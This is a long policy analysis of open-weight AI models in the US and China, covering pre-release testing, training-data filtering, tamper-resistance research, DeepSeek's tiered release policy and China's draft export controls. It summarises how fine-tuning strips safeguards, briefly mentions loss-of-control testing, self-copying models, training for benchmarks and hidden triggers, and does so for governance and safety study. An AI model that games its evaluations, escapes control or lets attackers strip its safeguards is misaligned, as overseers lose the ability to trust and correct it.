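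Giving the other government the weights before release would allow every test, including fine-tuning. It would also let that government use the model for weeks before defenders elsewhere had it, or pass it to its own companies. If the developer then decided the model was too dangerous to publish, a rival state would already have a copy. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept this. Foreign testers could instead work on the developer's premises without taking the weights away, but the developer might then see the testers' most sensitive questions.

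Shared test methods require much less. Each country would test its own companies' models before release using a common procedure, and the other would repeat the tests once the weights were public. Each would have to trust the other's testers for a few weeks, after which the repeat tests would probably expose any false report. The two sides should share the procedure but keep some test questions private. Otherwise developers could train for the test, and the scores would make their models look better than they are, as DeepSeek's own figures for V4 Pro do.

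Independent testers could check models before release if developers gave them access. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent had the safety firms Alice and Fangcun test its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Cheng Yuan of Concordia told the South China Morning Post that third parties' independence was "key in raising trust in evaluation results". American officials may doubt the independence of a Beijing firm hired by the company it tests, just as Chinese officials may doubt CAISI's.

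A developer could invite one tester from each country and let both publish their findings. The American research group FAR.AI would be a plausible partner for Concordia. It has already tested V4 Pro and found its built-in safeguards brittle, and in July it held a workshop with Concordia in Shanghai on governing open-weight models. Each government would then have a report from a tester it had some reason to believe, and could compare it with the other tester's report before the developer released the weights.

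## How a decision to publish weights can be made safer

A developer who learns before release that a model is dangerous can retrain it, release it in stages or keep the weights private. In experiments, filtering the training data has given the most durable protection, at least for biology, but the experiments used models far smaller than the leading Chinese ones. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published unusually specific rules for deciding which of its models to release with open weights. The main weakness of these rules is that they loosen whenever another company publishes a stronger model.

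### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning dangerous biology by removing texts about it from the training data. They used a language model to list terms from 24,453 biology documents, then searched the whole training set for those terms. About 8 percent of the training documents contained enough of them to be flagged. A small classifier could then separate the documents about dangerous biology from the harmless ones. Because most of the filtering was simple word matching, it took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

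Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones. A model can score 46 percent by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a harder format that prevented models from comparing the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

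The team then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. One of those added safeguards soon failed even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

The ten-thousand-step attack took only about 17 hours on two accelerators, which would cost about $100 at $3 an hour each. Anyone who can afford that can probably afford ten times as much. Finding the right texts may be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and material that teaches real weapons work would probably be harder to assemble.

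A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a prompt containing relevant information. They point out that someone who can find the right paper can read it without the model's help. This is less reassuring about novices, who did much worse with the internet alone than with AI models in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

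It was unclear whether filtering training data would work in larger models, but Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that two filtering methods worked better as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. One method filtered individual tokens, so a mostly harmless article lost only its medical passages, and the other removed whole documents. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

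That trend is encouraging, but Kimi K3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. Casper and colleagues note that bigger models may learn more from the few dangerous texts a filter misses, and so may need stricter filtering. The filter also has to work in every language in the training data, since a list of English terms would miss a Chinese paper on the same subject. It is still not obvious which texts to remove to limit a model's hacking ability.

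*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative to filtering: the developer trains the model so that unwanted knowledge collects in certain weights, then deletes those weights. So far researchers have tried this only on small models with harmless stand-ins, such as knowledge of Spanish. They expect it to be weak, as filtering is, against an attacker who supplies the missing information in a prompt.

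### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to alter. In one approach, they repeatedly fine-tune the model as an attacker would, then adjust its weights so that the attack achieves less. Researchers who invent such defences often report that the defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

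The discrepancy arises partly because each team chooses its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* (2026) applies a common set of nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences. The toolkit is public, so American and Chinese laboratories could run identical attacks on the same weights. Few developers report tampering tests before release. Casper and colleagues could find one for only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss.

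Ordinary refusal training takes few resources but does little to stop a determined attacker. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes how the company used little computing power to train Nvidia's Nemotron to decline risky requests while still completing similar legitimate ones. Such training helps businesses that run the model as supplied.

### Staged release

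A developer can release a model in stages, first to selected testers, then through an API, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. At each stage, the developer can watch how people use the model and change the safeguards or stop. Moonshot and Z.ai both did a short version of this in the summer, publishing a model's weights about two weeks or less after announcing it.

People using a filtered service may behave differently from people who have the weights. Developers can narrow this difference by selling fine-tuning through the API for a while before release, without restricting what people train on. Casper and colleagues suggest that this would show developers more realistic misuse. It would also let outside testers fine-tune the model before its release, which ordinary hosted access does not allow. But a patient criminal who knows that the weights will be public in a month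 has no reason to misuse the model while the developer is watching.

Developers could also withhold part of the network, so that users run some layers on their own machines and the developer runs the rest. The two parts have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. If only a few layers are withheld, an attacker may be able to reconstruct them. Encryption could make a model unusable without the developer's help, but current methods only handle models with tens of millions of parameters.

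### What hosting platforms can do

After release, a site such as Hugging Face can remove a model and any modified versions that break its rules. This makes the model harder to find for anyone who doesn't already have a copy. Removal may work better for very large models, since few people will want to publicly host a 1.56-terabyte file like K3's.

The site first has to find the offending models. Casper and colleagues report that platforms already struggle to do this reliably, and Qwen alone has more than 170,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. Fine-tuning each one to see what it could be made to do would be very expensive. Comparing weights is more promising, because statistical tests can help show whether one model descends from another, even under a new name. A takedown would also have to cover Chinese sites, which Hugging Face does not control.

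### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

In DeepSeek's 12-page policy summary, many of these measures depend on how capable a model is. The summary covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation such as deceiving people on a large scale, and loss of control, including models that copy or improve themselves autonomously. In each area, Cheng explains, DeepSeek tests what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough.

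DeepSeek assesses its hosted service and its open weights separately. It can therefore approve a model for its website and API but refuse to publish the weights.

Before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, and puts it in one of three tiers. It assigns a separate tier for each area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A mediocre model that is unusually good at hacking would therefore still face closer scrutiny.

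| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | red-line analysis, mitigation measures, guardrail-free testing, consideration of staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | equal to or above the closed frontier | red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and the ethics committee's approval |

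In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek judges how close the remaining risk is to a level it considers unacceptable. The red-line categories come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to ChinaTechNews. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the risk is too high, DeepSeek can postpone the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will prioritise safeguards that still work after release. This should favour filtering the training data, but a developer has to filter the data before knowing which tier the finished model will reach.

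Cheng lists testing without guardrails as a condition for the L2 tier, but *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release this way. DeepSeek's approach is more sensible because people who download a model get no server-side filters at any tier. As with CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, the results will understate the worst case unless DeepSeek also fine-tunes the model.

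DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the company's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* notes that the committee may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of the teams that release them. This separation is useful, but the regular committee members all work for a company that wins users by releasing models. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

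### How a model can drop a tier without changing

Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a test of hacking and the best closed model scores 80. DeepSeek has a new model that scores 61, which puts it in L2, so DeepSeek needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. Before the committee decides, another laboratory publishes a model that scores 62. DeepSeek's model is now weaker than the strongest open model and drops to L1, so DeepSeek can publish it without the committee's approval, even though its hacking ability has not changed.

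A reasonable argument for this is that once criminals can download a model that scores 62, withholding one that scores 61 protects almost nobody. But the argument does not apply to the boundary between L2 and L3, which moves with the closed frontier. A DeepSeek model that scores 81 is in L3 while the closed frontier is at 80. If a closed company then releases a model that scores 88, DeepSeek's model drops to L2 and no longer needs a documented safety margin. The best model that criminals can download still scores 62, so publishing DeepSeek's model would give them just as much new ability as before.

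Real scores could have the same effect. In July, the British and American institutes reported that GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. If GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model at hacking until Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, a new model scoring 28 percent would have moved from L2 to L1 that day.

The reference can change often. Lambert's timeline of important open models includes GLM-5.2 in June, K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. American companies can change it too. In early October, several Western firms released open models within about a week (Capelouto, 2026, *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear*). One of these models was Reflection AI's Beam, which targeted GLM-5.2 (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*).

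This makes a relative rule only as strict as the least careful publisher of strong models. For example, nine out of ten laboratories in the two countries might refuse to publish any model that scores above 60, while the tenth publishes one that scores 75. If the other nine use DeepSeek's tiers, each can then treat a model that scores 74 as L1 without changing its policy. This is true whether the tenth laboratory is in California or Beijing.

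The higher tiers may also apply less often than their descriptions suggest. In its November assessment, Concordia AI placed DeepSeek's own flagship, V4 Pro, below the best open models in every area it tested, so V4 Pro would probably have been in L1. L3 may be rarer still. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites AISI's estimate that the leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. An open developer who only keeps pace with rivals will seldom reach L3 in hacking as long as that gap lasts.

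DeepSeek's policy contains a partial remedy. For each identified harm, the company will record how severe and how likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is, and how much the release adds to the risk, both by itself and together with earlier releases. The cumulative figure could reveal a series of small increases in risk that no single comparison would catch. But a model in L1 can be published without the committee's approval, so the committee, which is best placed to object, may never see the figure.

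### Absolute thresholds and American practice

OpenAI used an absolute threshold when it assessed whether an attacker could push gpt-oss to "High" capability. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. If the group had found that the model exceeded the threshold, the existence of a stronger rival model would not have changed that finding.

OpenAI's second test compares a new model with existing open models in biology, which covers a gap in rules that set only an absolute limit. If the limit is 70 and the best open model scores 60, a new model scoring 69 is under the limit but still gives criminals much more help than they had. Meta and Reflection AI have also compared their models with existing open ones. When a developer relies mainly on such comparisons, its standard can drift as DeepSeek's does.

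OpenAI also involved outsiders more, by showing METR (2025) and other reviewers an early draft of its fine-tuning study before release. METR examined the method but not whether OpenAI should publish the weights, so OpenAI made that decision itself, as DeepSeek will. Nvidia and Microsoft issued guidance on open models in October, but it covered the risks businesses take when they use the models rather than the decision to publish them.

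Absolute thresholds have their own problems. No international agreement sets one for open weights, so someone has to choose the limit. A company that keeps to a limit of 70 after a rival has published a model that scores 75 loses users without making anyone much safer. The right limit may also change, because a hacking skill that is dangerous today could be tolerable once hospitals and banks have fixed the flaws it exploits.

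A better rule would use the comparison with existing open models to decide how much testing a model needs, and an absolute red line to decide whether to publish it. DeepSeek already comes close to this for L2 and L3, and could extend the red-line analysis to L1. It could also count an open model as a reference only if its developer had put it through a comparable safety review, so that a careless release would not weaken the standard for other developers.

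### What outsiders cannot see

DeepSeek's policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. The experts have to choose the tests and the reference models, and these choices can determine the tier of a model near a boundary. For example, GLM-5.2 had two scores on ExploitBench in July, 24 and 21.4 percent. A model scoring 23 percent would have been in L1 if the first score was the reference and in L2 if the second was. ChinaTechNews describes the closed reference models as those available through an API, which would presumably exclude Mythos. Excluding it would make the policy stricter, because a model would need less capability to reach L3.

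The experts also decide what counts as a sufficient safety margin. Without the full analysis, which DeepSeek has not promised to publish, outsiders could not tell a model far below the red line from one just below it. They cannot check the data filtering either. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company scored 0 on disclosure of how it acquires its training data.

DeepSeek's choice of tier is one part of the decision that foreign laboratories can check fairly well. Once the weights are public, they can test the new model alongside the open models available at the time. If DeepSeek had wrongly placed a model in L1 and skipped the committee, the laboratories could probably show it, though only after the release.

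## What China gains from openness and how it is starting to control it

China's leaders promote open-weight models because publishing weights helps Chinese companies cope with a shortage of chips and win users abroad. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on the most powerful models, but the draft lets developers continue publishing weights almost freely. Most of the draft would keep Chinese technology away from foreign companies and governments, and only a small part deals with criminals or terrorists.

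### What China gets from published weights

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only five percent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, a Jamestown Foundation analysis, Cheung and Wang (2026) see this shortage as a main reason for Beijing's support of open weights. They add that America's four biggest technology firms spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while the comparable Chinese firms spent under $40 billion. Liang's estimate of two years is far longer than the gap of about four months that tests show between open and closed models, but he had a reason to emphasize the hardware shortage to investors.

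Chinese start-ups don't have enough chips to serve their users easily while also training the next model, as Webster notes. Publishing weights eases this shortage in two ways. Other companies' servers answer many of the users' requests, and developers elsewhere adapt the model on their own machines and share what they learn, so the original company can use their improvements in its next version. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements and the improvements lead to wider adoption.

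Neither of these helps with the initial training, which the developer still has to pay for. Some of what Chinese laboratories have achieved with few chips also has little to do with openness. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that they rely on efficient designs such as mixture of experts because they lack hardware, a reason that would apply equally if they kept their weights private.

Chinese chipmakers also benefit from open weights. Much of Nvidia's strength comes from CUDA, the software that programmers use to write code for its chips. To make a model run well on a Huawei chip, engineers have to rewrite the code for the model's heaviest calculations and check that the answers don't change. With a closed model they need the developer's help, but with published weights they can start at once, and anyone who wants to run the model becomes a possible customer for the chip. Nvidia's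 engineers can work on the same published models. According to Cheung and Wang, Liang said domestic products were "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's advantage, but also that it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's and that factories could not make enough Huawei chips.

Another benefit is independence from the supplier. A Chinese bank that used a foreign closed model would send its data abroad to a company that could end the service at any time, as happened to many foreign users of Claude Fable 5 in June. A Chinese closed model would keep the data in the country, but its owner could still switch it off. If the bank has the weights, it can run the model offline and fine-tune it on confidential records. The same applies to ministries and the armed forces. Gu Lingyun of Peking University calls open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

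Openness helps Chinese companies enter markets where people distrust them. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, has said that its flagship model was closed in 2024 and that DeepSeek's success with R1 changed management's mind. Li said that a Chinese company that wants American customers has to be open because "people just don't accept your API". Once a model is well known, some of its users will pay for the company's own service. Alibaba is less sure that this works. Chinese media reported in January that its technical team wanted to release weights in full, while management cared more about API revenue.

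Beijing also hopes to gain influence. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is headquartered there and promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to finance development, except that the new organisation mainly offers access to models. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin expects countries that use Chinese models to "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them. This is more a hope than a finding, because a government that downloads a model under the MIT licence takes on no obligation to China and can replace the model whenever a better one appears.

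Beijing could hold back its few strongest models and keep much of what it gains from openness. A developer could give the weights to a bank or a ministry under a private contract. Members of the new organisation might be content with last year's model, and most downloads are of small models anyway. The main losers would be companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose reputation abroad depends on their strongest models, and the chipmakers that want to show they can run them.

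### Three readings of Xi's speech

Xi opened the Shanghai conference on 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. He urged countries to encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", which many foreign observers took as an endorsement of open weights. In the same speech he called for AI to be secure and controllable, with better measures against loss of control, and for laws, technical monitoring and early warning systems.

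Webster thinks the speech shows that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two aims. The phrase about openness dates from China's 2017 AI plan, before large language models existed, and pairing development with security is standard in Chinese policy. Webster argues that the government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3, so officials evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. After many conversations with Chinese and foreign experts, Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change officials' minds, since China already watches its internet closely, but thinks cyberattacks that hurt Chinese interests might.

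In its July article for The Wire China, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) expects openness and security to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier. It also warns that officials lack reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, so they may misjudge which models to restrict and allow the release of a dangerous one.

Cheung and Wang see less of a conflict. They argue that the party's idea of national security includes economic development and independence from foreign technology, and that open weights serve both. In their view, Beijing has made a calculated choice and will deal with the remaining risk by sorting models into tiers.

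The main disagreement is over how long the policy will last. K3 was a weak test of this because British and American testers found its hacking ability well below the frontier. GLM-5.3 was a stronger test. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests it fully completed 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12 percent), while Claude Mythos Preview completed 56 (14 percent). Beijing still let Z.ai publish the weights in August, which suggests that its tolerance in July was more than a response to weak models. But CAISI's broader tests put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier, so officials may still have thought they had some margin.

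### From advice to export controls

China's first steps towards controlling open models were mild. In 2025 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, advised developers on security flaws but left the decision to publish with the company.

Legal scholars had more ambitious ideas. At a roundtable in May 2026 convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

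| Tier | Type of open-source technology | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | basic and general-purpose | the developer files a notice with the regulator |
| 2 | strategic and frontier | export controls and a security assessment |
| 3 | core technology bearing on national security | in principle no open release, or only a limited and strictly controlled one |

Huang Li, whose research had support from a national social science fund, proposed a list of models that developers may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone find flaws in computer systems or work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons.

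Chen's tiers depend on how important a technology is to the country. A very efficient training method could be in the top tier even if it were useless to a terrorist, while a small model specialised in pathogens might look unimportant. Huang's list depends instead on the harm a model could do, which is much closer to what Washington would want to discuss. But its second criterion is too broad, since nearly every good coding model can find some software flaws. Applied literally, it would end open release of the models that have made China's developers famous. DeepSeek's own tiers, from December, are also based on dangerous abilities, but they are company policy, not law.

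Both proposals came from scholars. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, Reuters reported on 7 July. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described the plan as simple licensing for weaker models and closer control and monitoring for stronger ones, whether open or closed. According to CNAS, the strictest option was to bar public release.

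Officials in those talks also considered making it an offence under the National Security Law to leak or steal Chinese AI technology, and restricting the funding of AI start-ups, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). They asked companies whether foreign firms such as Qualcomm and TSMC should be barred from making advanced chips to Chinese designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Another proposal was tighter oversight of foreign acquisitions of Chinese companies, particularly those that make AI agents.

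Manus, a Chinese start-up with a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta said it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and blocked the deal in April 2026. By August, Manus had called it off. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026), an article in the magazine South Reviews, argues that the case did much to shape the export rules that followed.

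### What the October draft covers

China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies has two parts. One lists technologies that nobody may export, and the other, which is much longer, lists technologies that companies may export subject to restrictions (CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025)). On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 23 technologies in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine (商务部, 2026). Of these 40 technologies, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The public had until 15 November to comment.

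The 23 AI technologies fall into four groups: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The prohibited technologies include models trained on "core data", the more sensitive of two classes of protected data in Chinese law. They also include high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work, and AI techniques for generating and mutating malicious code. The restricted technologies include AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, several kinds of advanced chip design, and technology for linking ten thousand or more accelerators into one cluster.

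The draft restricts a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions, which both 荣 and Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, report:

- the developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it is among the ten most capable in the world.

A model trained on "important data", the less sensitive class, is restricted whatever its size.

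Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. The compute threshold of 10^26 calculations is harder to reach for models with few active parameters. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token of text. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so each token takes 624 billion calculations, and Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. That is so much text that K3 probably falls short unless its post-training used a great deal of extra computing power.

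A model's size is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. GLM-5.3 scored close to Mythos on ExploitBench, but it has 753 billion parameters, well under half the threshold. DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion, is also below the threshold, although 荣 counts it among the world's top ten. The ranking condition could cover such models, but rankings differ, as they did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model can also drop out of the top ten without changing, just as it can drop a tier under DeepSeek's policy. The size and ranking conditions are good examples of the badly drawn lines that CNAS warned about in July.

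The thresholds for agents are more detailed but depend just as much on the choice of test. An agent is restricted if, for example, it can split a job into at least 20 steps with 80 percent accuracy and complete 90 percent of them, or choose among 200 outside tools with 90 percent accuracy. Many agents would meet these thresholds if the test jobs were easy, and perhaps none would if they were hard.

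### How open releases would be treated

A developer who publishes weights literally exports the technology, since people abroad can download it. But MOFCOM treats publication more leniently than most other ways of taking a restricted model abroad. The ministry's spokesperson explained the differences in a Q&A reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment once the draft takes effect |
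|---|---|
| its weights are already public | outside the controls |
| a developer newly publishes the weights | automatic licence, issued more or less on application |
| a company installs it on a foreign customer's servers | within the controls |
| a company installs it on its own cloud abroad | automatic licence possible if the risk is low |
| users reach it through an API, app or website | outside the controls |

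This arrangement suits China's economic interests. Developers keep the publicity from open release and can sell access to their services abroad without a licence. MOFCOM keeps control over private transfers to foreign companies, which might otherwise obtain an unpublished model and the know-how to run it.

The controls are almost the wrong way round for preventing misuse. They cover the transfer of an unpublished Chinese model to a known customer, such as a hospital in Brazil that wants to run it on its own servers, but the licence is automatic if the developer posts the same model for everyone, including criminals. The developer could even publish a model to avoid the paperwork of licensing it privately. With automatic licences, MOFCOM would at least learn of a release beforehand, but the spokesperson presented them as a convenience, without calling them a safety check.

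From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, the ministries require a company to register on MOFCOM's website before it exports any of the listed technologies, even if it started the export earlier. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology to someone abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under foreign control, and MOFCOM can add other cases. The company reports the sender, the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. These details fit a contract with one foreign customer better than a file that anyone can download.

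DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first to register. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that both had done so and could release models openly and license them abroad. It added that AI companies could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". The interim rules only require companies to register, though some English-language coverage, such as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), called this approval. According to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), the account argued that officials had explained what they would leave alone in more detail than what they would control.

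The registration that MiniMax announced to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October covers models it had recently released and others it expected to release, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). MOFCOM can hardly have examined the finished weights of models that were still to come. Together with the speed of the process, this suggests that registration records a company's plans and does not assess how dangerous its models are.

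Industry welcomed the result. In 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), a brokerage analyst said foreign customers had been waiting to see whether Chinese models were legally safe to use, and a start-up founder said smaller companies had held back abroad because they had to guess what was allowed. Large open releases also continued. While the interim rules were in force, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which is well above the proposed size threshold. In October, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS had described the draft as signalling "a potential shift" away from openness, on the CNAS page for its article in The Wire China. The releases that followed show no such shift so far, but MOFCOM now has a licensing system it could tighten later.

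### Criminals or competitors

One reason MOFCOM gives is that techniques such as AI-driven generation of malicious code could threaten China's security and "the common security of mankind" if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained them. Its spokesperson also said China wanted to work with other countries on the spread of AI technology and on loss of control. These concerns are close to those Bessent raised in May, and China now cites them in explaining a proposed rule. The draft's ban on exporting certain technologies for handling pathogens serves a similar purpose.

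Such bans would stop a Chinese company from selling a specialised attack tool abroad, but they would probably do little to stop a criminal from downloading a general model, removing its refusals and using it to write an exploit. MOFCOM could in theory classify any strong coding model as technology for generating malicious code, but then it would have to prohibit the releases it promises to license automatically.

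The rest of the AI list is easier to explain as protection against rivals. A criminal gang has no use for the design of a three-dimensional chip or for software that coordinates ten thousand accelerators, but a foreign competitor might. The rules on ownership and foreign control would have applied to a deal like the sale of Manus. Controls on models trained on protected data may have a third purpose, which is to keep state secrets from foreigners. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), published in the state-run newspaper, cites no concern about terrorism in its opening summary of expert opinion. Its experts speak of national security and of preventing "the outflow of core technologies" now that China exports technology as well as importing it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also presents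 the proposal as part of China's competition with Washington, though MOFCOM insists that it targets no particular country.

China plans to vary the controls by political relationship. Xinhua reported that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization will get extra support for technology exports needed for joint training, sharing and rule-making. Controls aimed mainly at criminals would depend less on membership than on whether a country could keep the technology away from them.

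Both motives therefore apply, but to different parts of the list, and Washington shares only a small part of it. MOFCOM could enlarge that shared part by making the automatic licence for open releases depend on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as those DeepSeek now promises to run on its stronger models. A ministry official would then see the results while the ministry could still keep the weights private by refusing a licence. MOFCOM could also use this power to protect a commercial advantage, and foreigners could not tell which reason had decided the case because they cannot test unpublished weights.

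## What the United States wants from open models and what it can do about Chinese ones

The US government wants American open-weight models to spread around the world, but many American companies prefer Chinese ones because they are cheap. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, officials reportedly considered a ban. Washington has since restricted which models its agencies may use and what computing power Chinese developers can rent. These measures mostly serve competition with China, and none of them can prevent criminals from using a model once it is published.

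### American interests in open models

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open models because start-ups can build on them without depending on a closed provider, and organisations with sensitive data can run them on their own machines. It also sees them as a source of influence abroad, since American open models could become the standard in business and research. The plan lets developers decide whether to publish their weights. It also tells CAISI to look for censorship and security flaws in Chinese models, so it treats their openness as a possible threat.

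Companies that use open models mostly want low prices and the freedom to customise. By late July, enough of them had switched to Chinese models that the Associated Press described AI as China's "hot new product in the United States" (carried by WTOP News as *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic lose business when customers switch. Both were preparing to go public that summer, and some critics suspected them of supporting restrictions to get rid of cheaper rivals, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides over*.

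Nvidia has a different interest, because widely used open models increase demand for its chips whichever country the models come from. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, the American developer of Beam, and was discussing a larger stake or hiring Reflection's core team.

Security officials worry about dependence on China, hidden flaws and lost leverage. Dependence is a weaker objection to downloaded weights than to an app, because China can't switch off a copy running in the United States. But a company that has built its products around Kimi will want the next version, and China's October proposal would create a licensing system that MOFCOM could use to block its release. The worry about hidden flaws is harder to answer, because no test can prove that a model has no secret trigger.

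The United States loses leverage in two ways. Washington has spent years restricting China's access to chips, but the threat of further restrictions worries Beijing less when Chinese models keep improving anyway. The US government also showed in June that it could cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 within days, which it can't do to users who have moved to an open model.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

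Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, and American commentators immediately used it to support what they already believed. David Sacks, the White House's former AI policy chief, warned against regulation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"*. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, contrasted about a trillion dollars of American spending with China's much smaller total and called for a congressional investigation.

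On 20 July Axios reported that parts of the administration had earlier tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, and that K3 was reviving the effort. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, relayed the report and cited Chinese experts who said restrictions would expose American weakness without stopping China's progress. Bessent made his sanctions threat the next day.

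Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, then accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a chip that the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and of using GB300s in Thailand (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). He also said that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable.

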